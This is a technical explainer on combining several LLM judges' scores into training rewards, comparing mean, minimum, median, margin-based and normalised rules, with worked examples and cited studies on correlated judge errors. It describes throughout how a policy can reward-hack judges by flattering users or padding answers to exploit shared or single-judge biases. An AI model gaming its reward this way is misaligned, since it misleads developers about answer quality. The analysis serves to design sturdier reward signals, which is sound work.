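### Which errors a policy can exploit

Suppose each judge's score is the answer's true quality *q* plus an error *e*ⱼ. The true quality is the same for every judge, so it can be moved outside the rule:

min(*q* + *e*₁, *q* + *e*₂, *q* + *e*₃) = *q* + min(*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃)

Under each rule, the reward is the answer's true quality plus the mean, minimum or maximum of the judges' errors. Reward hacking means finding answers for which that mean, minimum or maximum is large.

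For example, suppose that flattering the user raises some judges' scores by three points, and that the judges make no other errors. The table shows how much reward the policy gains from flattery.

| Judges that overrate flattery | Gain under the mean | Gain under the minimum | Gain under the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

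Under the maximum, the policy only has to exploit one judge's weakness, and every added judge brings new weaknesses. Under the mean of three judges, one judge's error counts a third as much but still raises the reward, so Coste and colleagues say that averaging is not a conservative method. Under the minimum, the error adds nothing to the reward as long as at least one judge doesn't overrate the answer. If all three judges overrate flattery, by three, two and one points, the policy gains only one point.

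None of the three rules removes an error that all the judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the judges' disagreement doesn't reveal such an error either, because the gaps between their scores stay the same when every judge gives the same bonus.

### The harshest judge's veto

Taking the minimum protects against less than the table suggests. If at least one judge doesn't overrate an answer, the minimum can't exceed the answer's true quality. But training depends on the differences between answers' scores, and a judge can underrate every answer while still scoring worse answers above better ones.

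Suppose a short answer and a padded version of it both deserve a 7. Judges 1 and 2 give both versions a 7. Judge 3 scores harshly and favors length, so it gives the short version a 4 and the padded one a 6. No judge overrates either version, but the minimum rises from 4 to 6, so the policy gains two points by padding. The mean rises only from 6 to 6.67, and the maximum doesn't change. The minimum rewards padding three times as much as the mean does because it uses only the scores from Judge 3, the least accurate of the three.

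Afrin and Shihab note that a judge's offset for a prompt cancels under the mean because it is the same for every answer. Under the minimum, the offset matters because it helps determine which judge's score is lowest. The minimum therefore works as intended only if the judges use similar scales. Otherwise, the lowest score may always come from the same judge.

Under the minimum, a single judge can also keep the policy away from good answers by rejecting them. The faulty judge in Yue and Vance's work taught their model to decline questions about the capitals of former states. Adding any number of sound judges and taking the minimum would not have prevented this, because the faulty judge's rejections would still have set the reward.

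The veto gets stronger as the ensemble grows. Suppose judges only pass or fail an answer, and each one wrongly fails a good answer 5% of the time, independently of the others. Under the minimum, the answer must pass every judge, so it fails 14% of the time with three judges, 23% with five and 40% with ten. In return, the minimum blocks nearly all bad answers. If each judge wrongly passes a bad answer 20% of the time, the answer gets past all three judges in only 0.8% of cases. Under the maximum, which requires only one pass, it succeeds in 49%. (Errors that judges share would make the minimum look less strict on both counts.)

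Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on why a judge gave a low score. If Judge 3 gave answer B a 5 because it was the only judge to notice a dangerous dose, the developer should want A to win, and only the minimum ensures this. If Judge 3 gave the 5 because it dislikes bullet points, the developer should want B to win. The score is 5 in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

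Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative, and Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse than the other rules they tried. Cetin and Celiktutan give a reason to expect mixed results. In their simulations, how much a system overestimated its future reward varied with the task, the stage of training and even the random seed. They argue that no fixed penalty can be right under all these conditions. The minimum of a given set of judges has no setting that could be adjusted to suit them.

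The maximum also tends to produce ties on short scales. If three judges each independently give 30% of answers the top score of 5, the maximum gives a 5 to 66% of answers, while the minimum gives a 5 to fewer than 3%. Under the maximum, many groups will therefore consist mostly of ties, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

### Combining scores or combining margins

So far, each rule has combined the judges' scores for one answer into a reward, and training has then compared the rewards. A developer can also compare first, by calculating each judge's margin (its score for one answer minus its score for another), and then combine the margins.

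For the mean, the order makes no difference. B's margins over A are +2, +1 and −2, which average 0.33, the same as the difference between B's mean of 7.33 and A's mean of 7.

For the minimum, the order matters a great deal. A's lowest score is 7 and B's is 5, so A beats B by two points when the developer combines scores, even though two of the three judges prefer B. When the developer combines margins, neither answer beats the other. The smallest margin of A over B is −2, from Judge 1, and the smallest margin of B over A is also −2, from Judge 3. A smallest margin above zero would mean that every judge prefers the same answer. It is a test of unanimity, and no pair in the example passes it:

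| Pair | Judge 1's margin | Judge 2's margin | Judge 3's margin | Smallest margin | Difference between minimum scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −2 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| A over C | −3 | +2 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| B over C | −1 | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A developer who takes the minimum of the scores would train on A over C, but one who requires the smallest margin to be positive would have no pair to train on.

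Unanimity is a stricter condition than a higher minimum. If every judge prefers answer *y* to answer *z*, the judge that gave *y* its lowest score gave *z* an even lower one, so *z* has the lower minimum. A higher minimum doesn't imply unanimity, as A and B show. But a judge's failure can make divided judges look unanimous. When Judge 3 wrongly gives A a 0, for example, B's margins over A become +2, +1 and +5.

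Another advantage of margins is that a judge's offset cancels out. Suppose Judge 1 takes six points off every answer to this prompt, giving A a 1, B a 3 and C a 4. The margins don't change, and all three means fall by two points, so B stays first. But the minimums become 1, 3 and 4, which are just Judge 1's scores, and C goes from having the lowest minimum to having the highest.

This does happen with reward models, because their scores have no fixed zero. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that if the models' scores for a prompt are shifted by different constants, the minimum and the median of those scores are "meaningless". To address this, they add a small penalty during training on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which draws the scores towards zero.

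*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead centres the scores by subtracting an estimate of each ensemble member's average reward for the prompt, then takes the minimum. This can change the winner even when no judge is unusually harsh. Judge 1's original scores of 7, 9 and 10 average 8.67, so its centred score for A is 7 − 8.67 = −1.67. Centring the other judges' scores in the same way gives minimums of −1.67 for A, −0.33 for B and −1.67 for C, so B wins. B would also win if Judge 1 scored every answer six points lower.

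A wins on the original scores because every judge gave it a 7, but it loses on the centred scores because Judge 1 scored the other two answers higher. So the minimum of the original scores favours answers that every judge scores highly, while the minimum of the centred scores favours answers that no judge places far below the alternatives. The centred version also gives one reward per answer, as GRPO requires. A judge's centred score for an answer is that answer's average margin over all the answers in the group, including a margin of zero over itself.

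A rule can also require less than unanimity. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks items by having several models compare them in pairs, and counts a win only if the share of models that agree reaches a threshold, such as 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Otherwise the comparison is a draw. Higher thresholds make the wins more certain but produce more draws, and in DPO a draw would mean discarding the pair. With three judges, the 75%, 90% and 100% thresholds all require unanimity, because two out of three is only 67%.

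### The median and the majority vote

The median is the middle score, which is 7 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, so B wins. One wrong score has little effect on the median. For example, A's is still 7 if Judge 3 gives it a 0 or a 10. But if two judges make the same error, they determine the result. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores because it works like a majority vote on a continuous scale. When the scores are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, whereas the mean is 0.67, which none of the judges gave. Across 168,383 sets of three scores, the median and mean differed most on the two criteria that required the most professional judgment, where switching to the mean would have changed more than half the scores by over 0.05. A benchmark may be right to avoid in-between values like 0.67, but they can be useful in training. With pass-or-fail judges,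 a majority vote gives an answer the same reward whether two or all three judges pass it, while the mean gives the policy a reason to prefer answers that all three pass.

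## Why averaging steadies a signal, and how shared errors limit it

On any answer, the squared error of the judges' mean score is at most the average of their individual squared errors, even if the judges are biased or all make the same mistakes. The minimum and maximum don't have this guarantee. The more mistakes the judges share, the less the mean improves on that average, and current models share a great many.

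### Better than the average judge

Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and three judges give it an 8, a 5 and a 6. Their errors are +2, −1 and 0, so their squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, which average 1.67. The mean score is 6.33, and its squared error is only 0.11. The gap between 1.67 and 0.11 is 1.56, which is the variance of the three scores. The same equation holds for any set of scores:

squared error of the mean = judges' average squared error − variance of their scores

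The equation holds because each judge's error is the mean's error plus that judge's distance from the mean. Squaring these sums and averaging them over the judges gives the mean's squared error, plus the variance, plus a cross term that is zero because the distances from the mean add up to zero. The equation also applies to the margins between answers, which training uses, because the mean's margin is the average of the judges' margins.

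Judge 3, however, was exactly right, and so more accurate than the mean. The equation compares the mean with the average judge, not the best one, and a developer who knew that Judge 3 was the best would do better to use it alone. Disagreement also isn't valuable in itself. If Judge 3 fails and gives a 0, the variance rises from 1.56 to 10.89, but the average squared error rises more, from 1.67 to 13.67, so the mean's squared error rises to 2.78.

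A smaller error also doesn't guarantee that answers are ranked correctly. Suppose one answer is truly a point better than another, and three judges give it margins of +1, +1 and −4. The judges' squared errors average 8.33, and the squared error of their mean is 2.78, consistent with the equation. But the mean margin is −0.67, so averaging ranks the worse answer higher, even though two of the three judges were exactly right.

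### Averaging as a hedge

Averaging is most useful when the developer doesn't know which judge is best, or when the best judge changes with the subject. Suppose Judge 1's errors have a variance of 1 in medicine and 4 in science, and Judge 2's have a variance of 4 in medicine and 1 in science. If the two judges' errors are independent and average zero, the variance of the mean's error is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 in both fields. Using one judge for everything would give a variance of 1 in its better field and 4 in its worse one, so averaging raises the variance by 0.25 in the first and lowers it by 2.75 in the second.

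The hedge can cost more than it saves if one judge is better everywhere. With two independent judges, the mean beats the better one only if the worse judge's error variance is less than three times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to about 1.7 times. (Correlation runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that rise and fall exactly together.)

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

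Suppose there are *J* judges, the errors of each have variance *s*², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*. The variance of the mean's error is then

*s*² × ( 1/*J* + (*J* − 1)*ρ*/*J* )

The first term shrinks towards zero as the developer adds judges. The second grows towards *ρ*, so the variance never falls below *ρs*². Dividing *s*² by the variance of the mean's error gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would give an equally steady average:

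effective number = *J* / ( 1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ* )

Averaging five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces error variance as much as averaging 5/3, or about 1.67, independent judges. At that correlation, averaging any number of judges reduces it no more than averaging two independent judges would.

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Limit |
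|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The effect on training shows in how often the mean ranks two answers correctly. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, where the answers differed in quality by *s*, a single judge ranked them correctly about 76% of the time. Averaging five judges with independent errors would raise this to 94%. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five would raise it to 82%, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to only 84%.

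### Three sources of error

A judge's score can be wrong for three reasons. Sampling noise comes from the randomness in how a language model writes, so the same judge can give the same answer a 3 on one call and a 4 on the next. Judge-specific error is peculiar to one judge and remains after averaging many calls to it, such as scoring answers with bullet points too low. Shared error is common to all the judges, such as scoring long answers too high.

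Suppose sampling noise has a variance of 2, and judge-specific error and shared error each have a variance of 1. The table shows how much variance remains after different kinds of averaging.

| Scores averaged | Sampling noise | Judge-specific error | Shared error | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to one judge | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Eight calls to one judge | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
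| One call to each of eight judges | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Eight calls to each of eight judges | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

Averaging repeated calls to one judge removes only the sampling noise. Averaging the same number of calls spread across eight equally good judges removes as much sampling noise and also most of the judge-specific error. Neither approach reduces the error that the judges share.

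### Calling the same judge again

Sampling noise can be a large part of a judge's total error. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score the four answers to each of about 1,730 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge gave the best answer the highest score in 71.7% of cases with one call per answer, and in 81.5% with the mean of eight calls. Three calls were enough for about 70% of that gain. Even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output the same every time but in practice doesn't, averaging eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

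Much of the improvement came from breaking ties, which counted as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If each tie had counted as half right, accuracy would have risen only from about 82% to about 84%. Breaking ties is still useful in itself for GRPO, which learns little from them, as long as the better answer gets the higher score.

Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, seems to break ties in the right direction more often than not. A developer who can see those probabilities can compute the mean from a single call, as the Apertus team did. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared this mean with the judge's most likely score, counting ties as half right, and found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs in RewardBench,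 an older benchmark. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 69% of the time. A variant that marks an answer down when the judge's scores for it spread downwards did slightly better overall, with 79.9% accuracy against 79.3% for the mean.

In the same tests, asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring made its scores less spread out and often less accurate. When the developer used the mean, scoring without an explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases.

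Lail and Markham argue that repeated calls reduce noise but don't add new judgment, and their results with smaller judges support this. Eight calls raised GPT-5.4 nano by 19.1 points, about twice the full model's gain, but only to 71.4%. GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with the same number of calls. With more calls, nano's top-ranked answer matched the full model's choice more often, but agreement levelled off at about 70%. Some of the remaining 30% may still be noise, but most of it is probably a real difference between the judges.

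### Rewording the prompt

Another way to get several scores from one model is to reword its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each judge prompt. Human annotators largely agreed that the paraphrases asked for the same task, but the scores still changed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, scores from repeated runs of one prompt agreed at 0.89. Across the original prompt and its four paraphrases, none of the five models averaged more than 0.47.

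Subasic and colleagues then used three datasets that also had human scores to test ways of combining the five scores. The plain mean did worse than a consensus rule, which accepts a score only if more than half of the prompts produce it.

| Rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Consensus of more than half | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
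| Consensus, or the mean if there is none | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The numbers are correlations with human scores. The consensus rule has an advantage because it gives no score when the prompts don't reach a consensus. Across all the tests with more than two possible scores, they reached one in only 59% of cases, and those were probably the easier ones. A combined rule that used the mean wherever there was no consensus beat the plain mean on only one of three datasets. In training, a developer could use the consensus rule to discard doubtful DPO pairs, but GRPO needs a reward for every answer in the group. The result therefore supports discarding uncertain examples more than it counts against averaging.

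### What disagreement measures

Removing judge-specific error requires different judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) introduced panels of different judges for evaluating language models, replacing one large judge with several smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better than the large judge, showed less bias towards models related to a judge, and cost less than a seventh as much.

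A developer with such a panel might expect the judges' disagreement to show how far to trust their mean. Afrin and Shihab prove that it measures something else. If the judges use the same scale and their errors have equal variance, the expected disagreement (the variance of their scores for one answer) is

*s*² × (1 − *ρ*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*

Averaging removes part of each judge's error variance, *s*², and leaves the rest in the mean. The part it removes appears as disagreement between the judges, and the rest is the variance of the mean's error. The two add up to exactly *s*². Averaging the equation with the 8, the 5 and the 6 over many answers gives this equation. For five judges with *s*² = 1, the split is as follows.

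| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

For judges of a given quality, the mean score is least reliable when they agree most. In practice the developer doesn't know *s*², so near-unanimous scores could come from judges that are all accurate or that all make the same mistakes.

A developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether they reflect true quality or an error the judges share. Three scores of 8 could mean that the answer deserves an 8, or that it deserves a 5 and all three judges overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that moving any amount from the true quality to the shared error leaves every score unchanged. To detect shared error, a developer needs outside evidence, such as an answer key or human ratings, or an assumption about what shared error looks like.

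A further problem with using one stronger judge as the outside evidence is that its mistakes look exactly like shared error. If it wrongly marks an answer down by a point, every judge in the ensemble appears to have overrated that answer by a point. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference judges solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. When they tried two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the two must have been a poor guide to the quality of open-ended answers.

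### How correlated real judges are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The judges did four tasks, three of which test inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item in these three tasks has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. In the fourth task, the judge picks the better of two answers from RewardBench.

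| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average correlation between judges on MNLI was 0.39, so any number of such judges is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine judges gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Item difficulty, measured by how much the human labels varied, explained only 7% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on MNLI.

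The best single judge clearly beat the vote on three tasks and roughly tied with it on the fourth. Finding the best judge required the correct labels, so a developer without them might not have chosen it. Kohli argues that these results are compatible with those of Verga and colleagues because their study compared a panel with the average individual judge. The equation at the start shows why the panel should win that comparison.

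Choosing judges from different companies helped only a little. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 between two judges from the same family and 0.39 between two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

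Most of these tasks measure errors across different items, but only errors that differ between answers to the same prompt matter in training. Judges might share fewer errors of that kind. But the RewardBench task, which comes closest to a direct test because each item compares two answers to one prompt, gave the lowest effective number of judges of the four tasks. Afrin and Shihab found something similar with continuous scores: four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

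Adding many more judges hardly changes the result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three inference tasks with 32 models and got effective numbers of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. They also measured how well the panel reproduces the way people's opinions divide, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another. By that measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Doubling the panel to 64 would add at most about 0.1 if the new judges resembled the old ones.

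The choice of judges matters more. Li, Yu and Li started from the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them to make the panel's errors more varied without lowering its accuracy. On every dataset, this increased their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the gain in accuracy is probably luck. But the result suggests that a developer shouldn't simply take the top models from a leaderboard.

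Evidence from far more models helps explain why. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure of similarity that takes into account the probabilities models give to each option.

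Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to what a judge does. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging any number of such judges would reduce error no more than averaging about 1.5 judges with independent errors. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in a human rating looks like an error that all 20 models share.

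### Correcting for shared errors

The scores alone can't reveal shared error, so any method that corrects for it has to make an assumption. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that true quality influences the judges' scores more strongly than length, style or any other shared influence. When judges give numerical scores, the method finds the strongest pattern in how the scores vary together, treats it as quality, and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that pattern.

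On six datasets with numerical human ratings, CARE came closer to those ratings than the other methods, and its error was on average 17% lower than the plain mean's. The largest improvement that Zhao and colleagues report, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote. On the same dataset, CARE's error was about 9% lower than the mean's. On a set of peer reviews, one of the weaker patterns that CARE set aside had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which suggests that the pattern reflected a real bias.

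But if the judges' bias toward length were stronger than their response to quality, the method would treat length as quality. A policy in training can cause this by writing answers that vary a lot in length but little in quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the method's choice against a small set of human ratings. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics, CARE did no better than the plain mean.

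Ignoring shared errors can also do harm. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes cases in which every judge is better than chance, yet a rule that assumes independent errors keeps making a fixed proportion of mistakes, however many judges the developer adds. The rule treats the judges' agreement on a wrong answer as strong evidence for it. A rule that accounted for how the errors depend on one another would make fewer and fewer mistakes as the panel grew, but developers seldom know how the errors are related.

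### What selection does to the remaining error

Even a small remaining error matters in best-of-n, which favours overrated answers. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this effect. When the reward is the judges' mean score, and apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the chosen answer's score overstates its true quality on average by at most

√( 2*v* log *n* )

where *v* is the variance of the mean's error, if the errors follow a normal distribution. (A similar limit applies to any errors whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's.) For 4 answers the limit is 1.7 standard deviations of the mean's error, for 64 it is 2.9, and for 12,500 it is 4.3. The quality lost by not picking the truly best answer is on average at most twice as large.

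Averaging five judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduces *v* to 60% of a single judge's. By the formula, the developer can then choose among about 100 answers with the same limit on overstatement that a single judge gives for 16. The actual overstatement may be much smaller than the limit. In simulations with 120 combinations of settings, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it.

Afrin and Shihab also tested selection with five real judges. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and an answer key showed which were right. Compared with using one judge, averaging all five reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on their common scale but raised the share of correct selections by only 2.8 percentage points, so reducing overstatement doesn't necessarily improve selection much. The mean picked a right answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum for 10.8%,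 and a single judge chosen beforehand for 7.5%, differences too small to show which rule is better. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 37% of the problems. The task was unusually hard for the model, which solved only 3% of items, so these differences may not carry over to a stronger model.

### From a steadier reward to a better model

Both arguments for averaging concern the scores of a given set of answers, but training changes the answers. The correlation between judges' errors is an average over the answers the developer measured, so an error that is rare among those answers hardly affects the correlation.

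For example, suppose that one answer in 200 flatters the user and that every judge overrates flattery by three points. The judges' other errors are independent, with a variance of 1. The shared error then adds only 0.045 to each judge's variance, so the correlation between judges' errors is about 0.04 and, by the formula, five judges are worth 4.3 independent ones. But the mean still gives flattering answers all three extra points, so training makes them more likely and they soon stop being rare.

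Averaging may even make the policy learn to flatter sooner. With one noisy judge, random errors partly hide a three-point bonus for flattery. The mean of five judges has less noise, so the bonus stands out more, and GRPO gives it more weight because it divides by the spread of the rewards. True quality also stands out more, which is the purpose of averaging. But averaging doesn't change the size of the shared bias relative to quality, and training will push the policy toward whichever is easier to increase.

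A steadier reward also doesn't guarantee steadier results. The policy may learn to exploit an error that all the judges share in one training run, but not in another run with the same judges and different random choices. Afrin and Shihab say that their limit can fail when a policy keeps training against the judges, because the policy may move to answers on which the judges' errors are larger than the developer measured. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness in ensembles of reward models. Afrin and Shihab's trial of DPO was too small to show whether their approach produces a better policy.

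## When judges differ in scale or in standards

The argument for averaging assumes that each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. This makes sense only if all the judges score the same quality on the same scale. If their scales differ, the aggregation rule can let one judge decide the result, even if the developer didn't intend that. If their standards differ, training can favour whichever standard is easiest to meet.

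### How one judge takes over

Suppose judge A scores answer X 4 and answer Y 8, while judge B scores them 9 and 8.5.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Y | 8 | 8.5 | 8.25 | 8 | 8.5 |

Judge A scores Y 4 points above X, while judge B scores X half a point above Y. A gives both answers the lower score, so the minimum depends only on A and is higher for Y. The maximum depends only on B's scores and is higher for X. The mean depends on both judges, but A's margin is eight times B's, so the mean is 1.75 points higher for Y.

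As with the harsh judge earlier, lowering all of B's scores equally wouldn't change whether X or Y has the higher mean. But if B scored both five points lower, at 4 for X and 3.5 for Y, X would have the higher minimum and Y the higher maximum, the reverse of before.

These four scores don't show why B's are so close together. B may use only a narrow part of the scale, so that a half-point difference indicates a strong preference. Or B may judge the answers to be about equally good, in which case A's scores should have more influence on the mean.

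### How far apart real judges are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, so a developer who compared judges by correlation wouldn't notice that Claude scored much lower than Llama.

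With a gap of 219 points, taking the minimum of these two judges' scores is almost pointless. If their other differences follow a normal distribution with the average variance that Sunkavalli measured, Sonnet gives the lower score on about 98% of essays, so the developer would pay for both judges but train almost entirely on Sonnet's scores.

Similar gaps appear in other tasks. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemma-4-31B gave higher average scores than the other four judges on all five criteria. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were more lenient than human experts. One of the four, Grok 4.3, averaged only 2 percentage points above the experts, but its scores had the widest spread of any judge's. A judge whose average is close to the experts' can therefore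 still have too much influence on a mean.

### Standardising each judge

The simplest fix is to have each judge score a held-out set of answers, then rescale all its later scores using the mean and standard deviation of the held-out scores. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which twelve models score one another's answers, uses this kind of standardisation to check its results. Suppose A's held-out scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and B's have a mean of 8.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

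| Answer | Judge A, standardised | Judge B, standardised | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1.5 | +2.0 | +0.25 | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| Y | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The mean now picks X, because half a point is a large gap for judge B. The minimum still picks Y and the maximum still picks X, but each rule now uses one score from each judge.

Standardising gives every judge's scores the same spread, whether that spread reflects quality or noise, so it can increase the influence of a bad judge. Suppose A's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality and B's have a correlation of 0.1, with independent errors. The mean of their original scores has a correlation of 0.90 with quality, because B's narrow scale gives it little weight. Standardising gives B the same weight as A, and the correlation falls to 0.68.

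The held-out answers also have to resemble the policy's answers, which change during training. If the policy starts writing much longer answers and judge B gives longer answers higher scores, B's mean from the held-out answers will be too low for the new ones. This doesn't matter when the judges' scores are averaged, but when the minimum is used, it can make A's score the lowest for nearly every answer.

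### Normalising within a group

A developer can do without held-out data by standardising each judge's scores within the group of answers to one prompt, then averaging the results. Every judge's scores then have the same mean and spread in every group. If a group has only two answers, each judge's better answer gets +1 and its worse one gets −1, however far apart the original scores were. X and Y would therefore tie under all three rules.

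Larger groups keep more information, but a judge that gives all the answers nearly the same score can gain far too much influence. In the next example, judge A's scores vary widely, while judge B gives three answers the same score and the fourth 0.1 points more.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Mean of scores | A, normalised | B, normalised | Mean of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
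| 1 | 2 | 8.6 | 5.30 | −1.34 | +1.73 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.25 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 7.25 | +0.45 | −0.58 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.25 | +1.34 | −0.58 | +0.38 |

Answer 1 rises from last place to second because B scored it a tenth of a point higher than the other three. After normalisation, B's score for it is +1.73, the highest possible in a group of four and higher than A's normalised score for the answer it gave an 8.

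Such small differences are often noise. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating of that answer. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. If a judge would normally give every answer in a group the same score, normalisation can turn one stray rating into the strongest possible preference. The developer can limit this by setting a floor on the standard deviation. With a floor of 0.5, B's extra tenth adds only 0.15 to its normalised score for answer 1. The right floor depends on how noisy the judge is.

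A judge that gives every answer in the group the same score has no influence. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on a weighted sum of four rewards, each normalised within the group. The reward for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps, when nearly every output followed the format. They therefore raised the weight of any reward that was still below its target during training, and found that this worked better than fixed weights. A reward that has levelled off can still matter in an occasional group. If one output in a group of eight breaks the format, its normalised format score is −2.65.

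Converting scores to ranks is a cruder version of the same fix. In a group of four, each judge's best answer gets 4 points and its worst gets 1, with tied answers sharing the average. Answer 1 gets 1 point from A and 4 from B, so its mean of 2.5 ties for second place. Ranks limit the effect of an absurd score, since even a score of 1,000 earns only 4 points. But a gap of a tenth of a point can count the same as a gap of six points, so ranks don't solve the problem of a judge that barely separates the answers.

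### Calibrating against human scores

Human scores for a sample of answers can be used to correct a judge's scores. Sunkavalli corrected each judge using some of the ENEM essays and measured the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) on others. The error was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each judge's average error reduced it to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, overfitted the sample and reduced the error only to 178.

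Most of this improvement comes from subtracting a constant, which helps with the minimum and the maximum but doesn't affect training on the mean. The remaining error of more than 150 points comes largely from disagreements about particular essays, which adjusting scores for level or spread cannot remove.

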